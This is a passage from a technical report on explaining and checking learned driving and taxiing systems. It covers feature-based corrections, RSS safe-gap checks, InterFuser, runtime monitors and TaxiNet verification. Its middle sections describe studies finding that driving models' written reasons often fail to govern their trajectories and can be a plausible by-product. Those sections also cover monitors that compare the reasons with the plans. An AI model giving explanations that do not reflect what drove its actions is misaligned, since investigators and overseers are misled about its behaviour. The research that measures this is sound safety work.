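Finally, they used the features to improve the model's choice among its 50 trajectories. A small added network predicted the errors in the model's scores and corrected them. This reduced the average distance from the human's trajectory, originally 1.40 metres, by 3.44% (4.8 centimetres). The same correction achieved 2.74% (3.8 centimetres) using the model's ordinary activations and 2.86% (4.0 centimetres) using an encoder trained from scratch on the task. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding a correction, and the sparse features contributed about a centimetre.

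All these tests were open-loop. Neither study shows whether changing a feature would make a car brake earlier and keep driving well afterwards.

### Written reasons

Other recent models come with their own explanation. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that first writes a short reason for its decision and then generates 64 positions, a tenth of a second apart. (NVIDIA's *LLM Info* gives its new name as Alpamayo 1.)

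A sentence such as "slow down because the van ahead has stopped" combines the two kinds of readable output, a driving goal ("slow down") and a state estimate ("the van ahead has stopped"). An investigator can compare the state estimate with the recording. Because the model writes its output in words, it isn't limited to quantities an engineer chose in advance.

In *Generate Trajectories, Reasoning Traces, and Auto-Labels with NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super*, which describes a later and larger model, NVIDIA claims that having both the text and the trajectory makes it easier to tell whether a failure came from perception, reasoning or action. In the late stop, "keep speed because the lane is clear" would point to a perception failure. "Slow down for the stopped van" next to a trajectory that holds 72 km/h would point to an action failure.

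Engineers and investigators can rely on the text to explain a trajectory only if it reflects what produced that trajectory. In the Alpamayo models, the trajectory generator has access to image features as well as the text, so it could use the images and ignore the text.

*Alpamayo-R1* offers some indirect evidence that the text affects the trajectory. The model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that output only trajectories, and reinforcement learning improved the consistency between text and action by 37%. But training a model to produce text can improve its planning even if the trajectory doesn't depend on the text, and the two can agree because both follow from the same images.

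### Changing the text to see whether the car responds

The direct test is to keep the images the same, change the text and see whether the trajectory changes. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models. They deleted the text, had a language model rewrite the decision, negated it with a fixed template, or inserted a decision from a different scene. For each edit they measured the average distance between the old and new trajectories.

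A model might react to a change in wording even when the meaning stays the same, so the researchers also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the trajectory moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the averages in metres.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Decision from another scene | Cameras blanked |
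|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | <0.01 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

(The ORION figures come from a different set of scenes.)

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, and its largest response was 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

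Manalu and colleagues call this weak coupling, but blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that a fifth of its effect could still be important. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory by 2.1 metres on average, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. For some decisions, though, 2.1 metres is very little. Over the trajectory's 6.4 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 64 metres if it carries on and 17 metres if it brakes to a stop at 3 m/s². If the written decision controlled the motion, changing "stop" to "proceed" would move the end point by 47 metres. The average also includes small sideways adjustments, so it doesn't show how the model responds to the most important edits.

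A second test compared the unaltered text with the trajectory. When AutoVLA's text stated a move to the left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes. The figures were 71 of 155 for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, both no better than chance.

This test may be unfair to the Alpamayo models, whose texts contain phrases such as "nudge right" for passing an obstacle. At 15 m/s a car covers 96 metres in 6.4 seconds, and on a gentle left-hand bend with a radius of one kilometre the road takes it 4.6 metres to the left. The test would then count a half-metre nudge to the right as a contradiction. Measuring cross-track error from the lane's centreline would have been a better check.

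AutoVLA's results also show that text can describe the motion accurately without causing it. The direction stated in the text usually matched the trajectory, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the trajectory. The driving instruction that AutoVLA receives as input may shape both outputs. An investigator could trust such text as a description of which way the car was going to go, but not as an explanation of why it went that way.

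In a third test, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object that the text had named as relevant. The new text never described the erased object as present, but the new trajectory did not always match the new text. They give an example of this mismatch but no overall rate.

The tests also leave some doubt about the effect of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's paper describes it as part of Alpamayo-R1's training, whereas Manalu and colleagues say the model they tested had only supervised training. The 37% gain in consistency may therefore not apply to that model.

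### Other evidence on written reasons

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's text in a single scene with reasons for contradictory actions, and the trajectory stayed the same each time. One scene doesn't refute the average effect of about half a metre that Manalu and colleagues found, but it does show that investigators can infer little about any one incident from an average effect.

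The models can also take text as input, and that text may influence the trajectory more than their written reasons do. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o false information in its text input. The model correctly wrote that the car was in a lane moving straight, but its trajectory followed the false information. Song and colleagues propose that driving models learn to plan from shortcuts in their text inputs and produce the written reasoning as a plausible by-product.

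Most of their evidence comes from training models with and without written reasoning, images or text inputs. Manalu and colleagues object that such comparisons can't show whether a particular trained model's trajectory depends on what it has just written. The objection is fair and is the reason for editing the text directly.

An investigator might also question the model after an incident. NVIDIA suggests this use for Alpamayo 2 Super. The model can draw a box around the object it refers to, so a person can check whether it is the right object. *CausalDriveBench* tested ten driving models and three general-purpose models with 7,285 questions about which objects affected the car and what would have happened without them. The best model, a general-purpose one, answered 70.6% correctly. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9%, below the 45.8% expected from guessing, although answers that the scoring software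 couldn't interpret counted as wrong.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was −0.1. This figure is rough because there are so few models, but it gives no sign that models that answer well also plan well. Chembu and colleagues also compared driving models with the general models they were built from. Training for driving lowered scores on the questions by 2 to 34 percentage points, and Alpamayo-1.5 had the largest drop.

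An engineer with access to the model can run the editing test on the incident itself. If the logged text is "keep speed because the lane is clear", the engineer can replace it with "slow down for the stopped van" and generate the trajectory again from the same images. If the car now brakes at 60 metres, the text can influence braking in that scene, and the next step is to find out why the model wrote that the lane was clear. If the trajectory still runs through the van, correcting the sentence would not have prevented the late stop.

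## Checking outputs against safety rules while the car drives

Software can check a network's outputs before the car acts on them, and overrule the network if an output breaks a safety rule. An investigator can also read the outputs afterwards, for example if the car stopped late.

The car from the last example is driving at 20 m/s towards a van that has broken down in its lane, and the network proposes a trajectory that holds 20 m/s. To check whether this is safe, the software needs the gap to the van in metres, both vehicles' speeds in metres per second, and a rule for how large the gap has to be at those speeds. It also needs a fallback, such as braking at 4 m/s², for when the trajectory fails the check. This kind of runtime check uses both a choice about the car's motion (the trajectory) and state estimates (the gap and the speeds).

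### Why a single command is hard to judge

Suppose the network's only output is a steering angle of two degrees. If the car's axles are 2.8 metres apart, it will follow a curve with a radius of 80 metres. At 5 m/s the sideways acceleration is 0.3 m/s², which passengers will hardly notice. At 20 m/s it is 5 m/s², close to the limit of grip on a wet road. The danger also depends on how long the network holds the angle. At 20 m/s the car moves 0.6 metres sideways in half a second and 2.5 metres in a second, which takes it out of its lane.

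Brake commands have the same problem. If each command lasts a tenth of a second, the car travels only two metres before the next one, so no single "brake: zero" command causes a crash until the car is already too close to stop. The check therefore has to include an assumption about the commands that follow.

A trajectory already specifies the car's planned motion for the next few seconds, but the car may be unable to follow it. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a set of checks and fallbacks for existing driving networks, tested in simulation. Before checking for collisions, its software adjusts the timing of each trajectory to limit acceleration to 3.5 m/s² and braking to 4 m/s², to avoid relying on impossibly short stopping distances.

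### The safe distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include one for following another car. It replaces a prediction of the network's later commands with a promise about how the car will brake. The minimum gap is

```
d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)
```

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are *v_r* and *v_f*. The response time is *ρ*, and *a* is the most the rear car may accelerate during it. After that the rear car must brake at *b_min* or harder, so *b_min* is its gentlest permitted braking. The hardest braking expected of the front car is *b_max*.

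Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 and 8 m/s².

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Response at the current speed | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| Rear car's gentlest permitted braking | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.1 m |
| Front car's hardest braking, subtracted | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25.0 m |
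| Minimum gap | | 40.4 m |

The rear car may still be speeding up when the front car brakes, so it could travel 10.25 metres during its response time and reach 21 m/s. It then needs up to 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the gap between them must be at least 40.4 metres when the front car starts braking.

The formula compares only the places where the cars stop. This is enough because the front car brakes harder. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

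When the gap falls below the minimum, the car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. For half a second it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s². Then it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and after stopping it must not set off until the gap is safe. Their proof considers each dangerous episode in turn. Every episode begins with just enough room for the proper response and ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, so none contains a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification to such proofs before any car drives. When several cars are nearby, the software calculates a limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and applies the lowest.

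The result depends heavily on the chosen limits. A response time of one second raises the minimum gap from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. Raising the car's guaranteed braking from 4 to 6 m/s² instead reduces the gap to 22 metres. If the front car could stop on the spot, the last term would vanish and the gap would be 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this much caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to settle the values.

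Under the limits in the table, the car in this report's opening scene is already violating the minimum gap. It is driving at 110 km/h, 50 metres behind a van doing 90 km/h, and it needs a gap of 101 metres, although at these speeds it would take nine seconds to reach the van.

### When the check receives a wrong distance

Suppose the true gap between the two cars at 20 m/s is 38 metres and the network reports 43. The check compares 43 with the required 40.4 and passes an unsafe state. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds as gently as the rule permits, the rear car needs 2.4 metres more than it has and hits the front car at about 16 km/h. Harder braking could prevent the collision, but the proof no longer guarantees that the rear car will avoid it. An error of five metres is ordinary. *DeepDriving*'s average error for the distance to the car ahead in its own lane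 was 4.7 metres.

A wrong speed estimate can also make the check pass a gap that is too short. If the network estimates the front car's speed as 22 m/s instead of 20, the minimum gap falls to 35.1 metres, so a gap of 38 metres passes even if the distance is accurate.

An RSS check would have caught the fault in only one of the two logs of the late stop. RSS requires a gap of 65.4 metres to the stationary van ahead. In log B, the estimates were accurate but the controller acted late, so the check would have braked in time. In log A, the check would have used the same overestimated gap as the controller and also reacted 25 metres late.

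Engineers can add a margin by subtracting five metres from every estimated gap. The 43-metre estimate then becomes 38 metres, and the check correctly fails the state. Covering log A would take a 25-metre margin, and the car would then have to stay more than 65 metres from everyone at 20 m/s. A margin doesn't help if the network hasn't detected a van at all.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy, with at least two independent sensing subsystems able to detect any object. If each misses one van in 10,000 and the misses are unrelated, both miss the same van once in 100 million. But if 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both subsystems, such as heavy spray, both miss the same van about once in a million, a hundred times as often. Two networks trained on the same recordings may also both miss an overturned lorry because the recordings didn't include one, and a wrong clock or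 map can cause errors in both subsystems.

*AutoAgent0* measures how much a check depends on the quality of its estimates. The driving network, SparseDriveV2, uses six cameras to produce trajectories, while the check uses a detector with its own camera, lidar and radar. The tests used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 CARLA routes, half of which contain unfamiliar situations.

| Version | Driving score | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
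|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 66.5 | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| Check added, with braking as fallback | 69.1 | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Detected objects also corrected | 76.0 | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Recovery manoeuvres added | 80.0 | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with true positions from the simulator | 81.4 | 90.3% | 0.110 |

The basic check cut collisions by almost four fifths but slightly lowered the route success rate. Restoring missed objects to the list and removing false ones improved both results. Using the objects' true positions raised the success rate by another seven percentage points. There was still about one collision for every nine routes, so perception errors were not the only cause.

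### InterFuser

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, combined a trained driving model with a hand-written safety controller. Their system, InterFuser, takes in three cameras and a lidar and has three outputs:

- ten waypoints, which determine the steering
- an object-density map of the surroundings
- the traffic state, meaning the traffic light's status, whether there is a stop sign ahead, and whether the car is at a junction

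The map is a 20 by 20 grid of one-metre squares that covers 20 metres ahead of the car and 10 metres to either side. For each square, the network gives the probability that an object is there, and the object's size, heading, speed and offset from the square's centre.

The controller first identifies which squares contain objects. It counts any square with a probability above 0.9. When the network can't locate an object precisely, it spreads the probability over several squares, and it's possible that none reaches 0.9. So the controller also counts a square above 0.5 if its neighbours all have lower probabilities. Without this neighbour condition, a threshold of 0.5 could count one car several times.

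Next, a tracker records how each object has moved and predicts its future motion with a moving average. For extra safety, the software draws pedestrians and cyclists at twice their size.

The controller then finds how far the car can travel along its route in half a second and in one second without touching anything. It subtracts two metres from each distance to get *s₁* and *s₂*. With *T* = 0.5 seconds and a current speed of *v₀*, it picks the highest speed *v₁* for half a second from now that satisfies

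```
(v₀ + v₁) T ≤ s₁
(v₀ + v₁) T + (v₁ + v₂) T ≤ s₂
```

where *v₂* is the speed after one second. Further limits apply to the top speed, which is 6.5 m/s (23 km/h), and to changes in speed. As printed, these permit a change of 2 m/s in each half second.

If the car is driving at 4 m/s and a stationary car is 8 metres ahead, 6 metres remain after the margin. The first line alone would let the car speed up to 6 m/s. The second line lowers the target to 3.3 m/s because the distance the car travels in the next second must also fit within those 6 metres.

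The printed formula is more conservative than necessary, because a car whose speed changes evenly from *v₀* to *v₁* covers only half of (*v₀* + *v₁*)*T*. At 6 m/s, with the same obstacle, the constraints have no solution, although braking at 4 m/s² would stop the car in 4.5 metres.

A simpler rule covers the traffic state. If the light isn't green or there is a stop sign ahead, the car makes an emergency stop.

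Shao and colleagues tested InterFuser with and without the controller on long routes through one CARLA town:

| | With controller | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 51.6 ± 3.4 | 43.9 ± 4.7 |
| Share of route completed | 88.9% | 96.3% |
| Hitting a vehicle, per km | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Hitting a pedestrian, per km | 0 | 0.02 |
| Hitting a fixed object, per km | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Running a red light, per km | 0.02 | 0.10 |

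One of the simplest rules cut red-light offences by four fifths, the clearest gain. The difference in vehicle collisions was smaller than the variation between runs. The car also completed less of each route. With a margin of three metres and a top speed of 4.3 m/s, the driving score rose further, but the car completed even less of each route.

Shao and colleagues traced 45% of the failures to undetected objects, 15% to inaccurate estimates such as a wrong speed or heading, and 15% to misread traffic lights. So at least three quarters came from errors in the quantities the controller relied on. The waypoints come from the same network, so they offer little protection against these errors.

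InterFuser ranked first on CARLA's public leaderboard in June 2022 with a driving score of 76.18, just ahead of TCP. It was still second with the same score in June 2025, according to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), but the leaderboard uses an old version of the simulator and had only 31 entries. *InterFuserDVS* (2026) adds a motion-sensitive camera to the design. It reports a score of 77.2 on long routes in one town, lower than ReasonNet and M2DA.

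InterFuser's results on newer tests are much worse. Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards*, adapted it to a newer simulator and the rules of Leaderboard 2.1. Averaged over four sets of routes, it scored 25.4, compared with 53.6 for TransFuser++. On one of those sets it scored 26.2, where Shao and colleagues had reported 91.8.

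Part of that drop comes from a change in scoring rather than worse driving. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) explains that version 2.1 calculates penalties differently, so scores from different versions aren't comparable. The adaptation may also have caused problems, since TransFuser++ scored only 2.5 on Longest6 in these tests, compared with 69 in Jaeger and colleagues' own tests.

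When a parked vehicle blocked a two-way road, TransFuser++ completed the whole route. InterFuser completed only 1.6% of it, possibly because its controller can stop for an obstacle but can't steer around it.

### How often checks intervene

*AutoAgent0* gives each trajectory a score between 0 and 1 for predicted collisions, staying on the road, progress and lane keeping, and rejects any below a threshold. The table shows the effect of different thresholds on 34 routes. (The collision counts follow from the published averages.)

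| Threshold | Steps with a rejection | Collisions | Routes timed out | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8% | 6 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.43 | 1.1% | 2 | 2 | 88.2% |
| 0.45 | 1.0% | 5 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 4.2% | 1 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 8.6% | 0 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest check prevented every collision, but more than a third of the routes ended with the car stuck. The results for 0.43 and 0.45 differ by three collisions despite nearly identical rejection rates, so small differences in this table mean little. At 20 steps per second, a 1.1% rejection rate averages one rejection every four or five seconds, although rejections probably come in runs.

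The rejection rate doesn't measure how many rejections were correct. Another experiment in *AutoAgent0* gives a rough idea of this for RSS, using a one-second response time and the same braking limits as the worked example. Across 160 routes, adding RSS to SparseDriveV2 raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5 but reduced the number of successful routes from 102 to 89. This would happen if the car had fewer collisions but got stuck more often.

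However, this was a weak form of RSS, because its braking replaced the network's trajectory only if the braking scored higher on a measure that also rewards progress. In one scene with animals crossing the road, the RSS rules called for braking, but the network's trajectory scored higher and the car hit the animals. A strict version would have braked there, but would presumably also have stopped needlessly more often in other scenes.

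In *LSRE* (2025), a learned risk detector raised false alarms in 8.29% of frames during 30 minutes of ordinary simulated driving, about two and a half minutes in total. Filtering the alarms over time cut this to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds.

A filter can also suppress a correct warning. One monitor tested in *AutoAgent0* checked the network's scores for uncertainty and acted only after three warnings in a row. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, there were fewer than three warnings in a row, so the monitor didn't act and the car hit the pedestrian.

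*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that compare a model's written reasons with its trajectory, on 9 unsafe and 91 safe plans. Monitors that took the lane's shape into account raised 18 to 38 false alarms. Even if the one with the fewest false alarms caught all nine unsafe plans, only one in three of its alarms would be right. Monitors that measured movement relative to the car itself did worse, catching five or six unsafe plans with 28 to 44 false alarms. Ordinary safety monitors, which ignored the text, caught at most four unsafe plans.

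On the road, the share of correct alarms would be even lower, because unsafe plans are much rarer than 9 in 100. If one moment in 10,000 were dangerous, and a check flagged 99% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones, only about one alarm in 100 would be correct.

How much harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds to it. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore weighs how much a monitor improves safety against how much it reduces availability. *RESCUE* (2026) tests whether acting on alarms from vision-language-action models leads to better outcomes than ignoring them. In its two main conditions, no monitor was shown to be better than never intervening. When the researchers chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the final test.

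### When the fallback is dangerous

Braking is the usual fallback, but it can cause a crash if the alarm is false. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for a shadow and stops after 25 metres. A driver travelling 20 metres behind at the same speed, who reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², needs 63 metres to stop but has only 45. If the first car braked at 3 m/s² instead, the gap would never fall below 13 metres, but that may be too weak when the hazard is real. RSS holds the driver behind responsible for the collision because the gap was too short, but that doesn't reduce the danger to the people in either car.

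A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is itself an obstacle. To avoid this, *AutoAgent0* gives the car 15 recovery manoeuvres, including reversing, changing lanes and a three-point turn. Adding them raised the share of successful routes from 74.0% to 83.4%, but collisions rose from 0.050 to 0.145 per route, because getting past a blockage is riskier than waiting behind it. When the software picked manoeuvres at random, there were 0.210 collisions per route.

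The software checks each recovery trajectory the same way it checks the network's own. If none passes, the car brakes, even if braking would not pass the check.

The software chooses manoeuvres by querying Opus 5, a general-purpose Anthropic model that can interpret images. A typical request took 4.2 seconds, during which the simulator paused. A real car at 20 m/s would travel 84 metres in that time, so *AutoAgent0* acknowledges the need for separate low-level safety control that keeps running during such waits.

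### Hazards that no rule mentions

A car can also break a traffic rule because its software doesn't include that rule. Atasever and colleagues built a planner that predicts other vehicles' motion and then searches for commands that follow the route without collisions. It completed 89.8% of its routes, but its driving score was only 20.4. They attribute the low score to the car frequently breaking traffic rules that the search didn't include.

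A written rule may also cover less than its name suggests. In the tests with SparseDriveV2, *AutoAgent0* compared only the last point of each trajectory with the map, so a trajectory that cut across a pavement and ended in a lane could pass the test for staying on the road. The scoring formula could also accept a trajectory that failed its time-to-collision test with another vehicle if it scored well for progress and lane keeping.

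A broader rule in RSS requires a driver to avoid any accident that can be avoided without causing another. In principle, this covers a ladder lying on the road, but the software can apply the rule only if some part of the system has detected the ladder and estimated where it is.

In one Fail2Drive scene, a wall with a picture of a road on it blocks the lane. SparseDriveV2 drove into the wall. With *AutoAgent0*, the car detected the wall, waited until it was gone and drove on. The detector included an extra module for static obstacles, trained on 2,520 labelled frames from the simulator.

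## Testing and proving safety through distance and heading errors

A runtime check protects a car only if the estimates it receives are roughly right. Before the car drives, engineers can work out how wrong those estimates must be to make the controller do something dangerous. Readable outputs make this easier to test because engineers can give a hand-written controller deliberately wrong distances and headings.

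### Feeding the controller wrong estimates

Error injection has two steps. Engineers first run the network on images taken from known positions and build a perception error model from how far each estimate is from the true value, in metres or degrees. They then simulate only the controller and the vehicle. At each step, the simulator adds an error drawn from the model to the true position and passes the result to the controller. Because the simulation needs no camera images, thousands of runs take little computing time.

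TaxiNet is a useful example because several groups have analysed it. It is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a camera on the right wing. A network estimates the cross-track error *p* and the heading error *θ*, and a hand-written controller turns them into a steering angle *φ*. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a small network with this law:

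```
φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ
```

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and points 10 degrees away from it, the law gives −0.74 × 5 − 0.44 × 10 = −8.1 degrees, which steers it back towards the centreline. A one-metre error in the estimate of *p* changes the steering by 0.74 degrees, and a one-degree error in the estimate of *θ* changes it by 0.44 degrees.

(The paper gives *p* in metres and *θ* in degrees but states no unit for *φ*. Degrees are the only plausible reading. In radians, the same position would call for a steering angle of more than 200 degrees.)

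With this law, as with *DeepDriving*'s, a constant estimation error moves the vehicle to one side. If the network always estimates *p* one metre too high, the aircraft settles one metre off the centreline. A constant heading error of one degree shifts it by 0.44 / 0.74 = 0.59 metres. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports that Boeing requires TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. A constant heading error of just over 2.5 degrees would break that requirement.

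Errors of the same size do far less harm if the simulator draws each one independently, because they largely cancel out. Suppose the position errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre, and the network produces a new estimate every second. At 5 m/s, the aircraft's distance from the centreline then has a standard deviation of only 0.28 metres, using a small-angle approximation. The chance that it is more than 1.5 metres from the centreline at any given moment is about one in ten million.

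If the simulator instead draws one error at the start of each run and keeps it, the aircraft ends up more than 1.5 metres out in 13% of runs. A histogram of the errors over many runs would look the same in both tests, so engineers have to measure how long the errors last as well as how large they are.

Real errors often persist from one image to the next because their cause, such as a shadow, is still in view. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, divided a set of TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network put the heading in the correct one of three ranges in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. Its errors in the dark images also favoured one side. When the aircraft was near the centreline and roughly straight, the network reported 621 times that it had turned to that side,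 and reported the correct state 499 times.

From these counts, Watson and colleagues calculated the probability that the aircraft would stray more than 8 metres or turn more than 35 degrees within 40 time steps. In each case the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting near the centreline and roughly straight. The worst-case probability was 0.030 in bright light and 0.551 in the dark. It was 0.307 when they pooled the images, as if the lighting could change at random at every step. The pooled model therefore understates this probability for a dark runway by almost half.

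The separate models for bright and dark images are better, but they still draw errors independently within each kind of lighting, so they give too little weight to a shadow that causes errors for ten steps in a row.

### Error bounds

Engineers can use an error bound to avoid guessing how errors follow one another. They then need to show that the controller keeps the vehicle safe for any estimates whose errors stay within the bound, and that the perception network's errors do stay within it.

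For the steering law above, the controller half takes only a few lines. If the errors are constant and push the same way, the aircraft settles at a distance from the centreline of

```
position error + 0.59 × heading error
```

in metres, with the heading error in degrees. The law is heavily damped, so errors that change over time push the aircraft at most about 1% further than constant ones. If the position estimate is never off by more than 0.5 metres and the heading estimate never by more than 1.6 degrees, an aircraft that starts on the centreline stays within about 1.5 metres of it. This covers every possible sequence of errors within the bound, including persistent ones. It assumes small angles and an aircraft that moves exactly as the equations say, without crosswind or skidding.

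The perception half of the proof is much harder because it needs an error bound that holds for every image the camera might produce, and nobody can list them all. An average error doesn't provide that bound. For example, *DeepDriving*'s average error of nearly five metres in the distance to the car ahead doesn't limit how large the error can be on a single image.

### Searching for failures

Fremont and colleagues looked for cases where the whole TaxiNet system fails. They used VerifAI, a toolkit that varies the conditions in a simulation and records when the system breaks a requirement. VerifAI set the aircraft's starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in the X-Plane flight simulator. TaxiNet then steered for 30 seconds.

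The aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course, so the researchers relaxed the requirement. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline, and then had to stay within that distance. In more than 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement only 55% of the time, and it left the runway in 9.1% of runs.

To find out which component was at fault, they gave the controller the true values of *p* and *θ* and repeated the failed runs. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's estimates had caused all these failures. An investigator can apply the same test to a late stop when the log contains distances.

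The conditions in the failed runs suggested several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It veered off completely about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses it and the markings disappear. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image. The fluctuations disappeared when the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

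They then retrained the network with the same number of images as before but a wider range of conditions.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random positions, weather and times of day | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same ranges, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

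The last version rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it typically strayed several metres there and did worse than the other retrained versions elsewhere. Adding more pictures of the crossing to an existing training set backfired. A network retrained that way met the requirement in 73% of runs, compared with 85% for one given the same number of extra ordinary images.

Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment. Their search showed that the perception half of the argument was false for this network and helped them improve the network. Finding no failures would not have proved that half true, because VerifAI did not vary conditions such as snow or a dirty lens.

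### The weakest condition on the estimates

The error bound of 0.5 metres and 1.6 degrees is stricter than necessary, because a large error does no harm if the controller still issues a safe command. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes software that works out exactly which estimates TaxiNet's controller can tolerate.

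They used a much simpler controller than the steering law above, with only three commands: left, right and straight on. The smallest version of their model divides the aircraft's position across the taxiway and its heading into three ranges each. An error means straying more than 8 metres from the centreline or turning more than 35 degrees.

The software first lets the estimates take any value, however wrong. It then finds the sequences that end in an error and works back from each error to the last estimate that could have prevented it. Ruling out only the harmful estimates gives the *weakest assumption*, which a network satisfies if and only if it keeps the modelled aircraft safe.

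Suppose the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the centreline and its nose points more than 11.7 degrees further to the right. Only a left turn will keep it on the taxiway. There are nine possible combinations of estimates, and three of them produce a left turn:

- the correct position and the correct heading
- the correct position, with the heading estimated as straight
- the correct heading, with the position estimated as central

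The network's position estimate can be wrong by several metres, provided that its heading estimate is right. If the network wrongly reports "central and straight", the controller steers straight ahead and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. A single limit in metres and another in degrees could not express how the acceptable position error depends on the heading estimate.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used error rates measured on 11,108 images to estimate how often a real network would meet such conditions. One of their error models draws the position and heading estimates separately. In the situation just described, it gives the correct position range 60% of the time and the correct heading range 52% of the time, so both are correct in 31% of cases. The weaker condition raises the share of safe estimates to 74%, but the other 26% would still send the aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far.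 On the other side, where the aircraft was well to the left, the model predicts that the network will report a central position 68% of the time.

The method scales well to finer divisions. When position was divided into 101 ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 92,709 states, and the software reduced it to a 301-state condition in 82 seconds on a laptop. Engineers can use the conditions as requirements when they train and test a network. Boeing was already using them to help write such requirements.

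The software can also produce a condition that uses only the estimates, so a monitor can check it while the aircraft is moving and stop the system when safety is no longer certain. The modelled aircraft never broke the limits with this monitor in place. However, the probability that the monitor would stop the system approached one as the runs got longer. It rose more slowly with a more accurate network.

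Păsăreanu and colleagues proved the controller half for their simplified aircraft. For the perception half, they had only the sampled error rates. They call it infeasible to check formally that the network meets the condition, because nobody can model the camera and its surroundings precisely enough.

### Adding up probabilities over a journey

Watson and colleagues accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and calculate how often the errors lead to a failure. They divide a journey into scenarios of fixed length, each with its own measured error rates. For TaxiNet, a scenario is 20 time steps in bright or dark conditions. The software calculates the effect of each scenario once and can then combine scenarios in any order. The initial calculation took about 80 seconds on a laptop.

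This is what makes the proof *compositional*. Suppose the probability of failure in one scenario is at most *ε*, and the aircraft finishes the scenario in a condition at least as favourable as the one the calculation assumed at the start. The next scenario can then use the same limit. After *k* scenarios, the probability of at least one failure is no more than

```
1 − (1 − ε)^k
```

In bright light, with a suitable start, Watson and colleagues obtained an upper limit of 0.01 on the probability of failure per scenario. Over ten scenarios in a row, the probability of failure is then at most 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. If the lighting may switch between bright and dark in any order, their limit is 0.306 per scenario, or 84% over five scenarios. The real risk may be lower, but this limit is too high to show that the system is safe.

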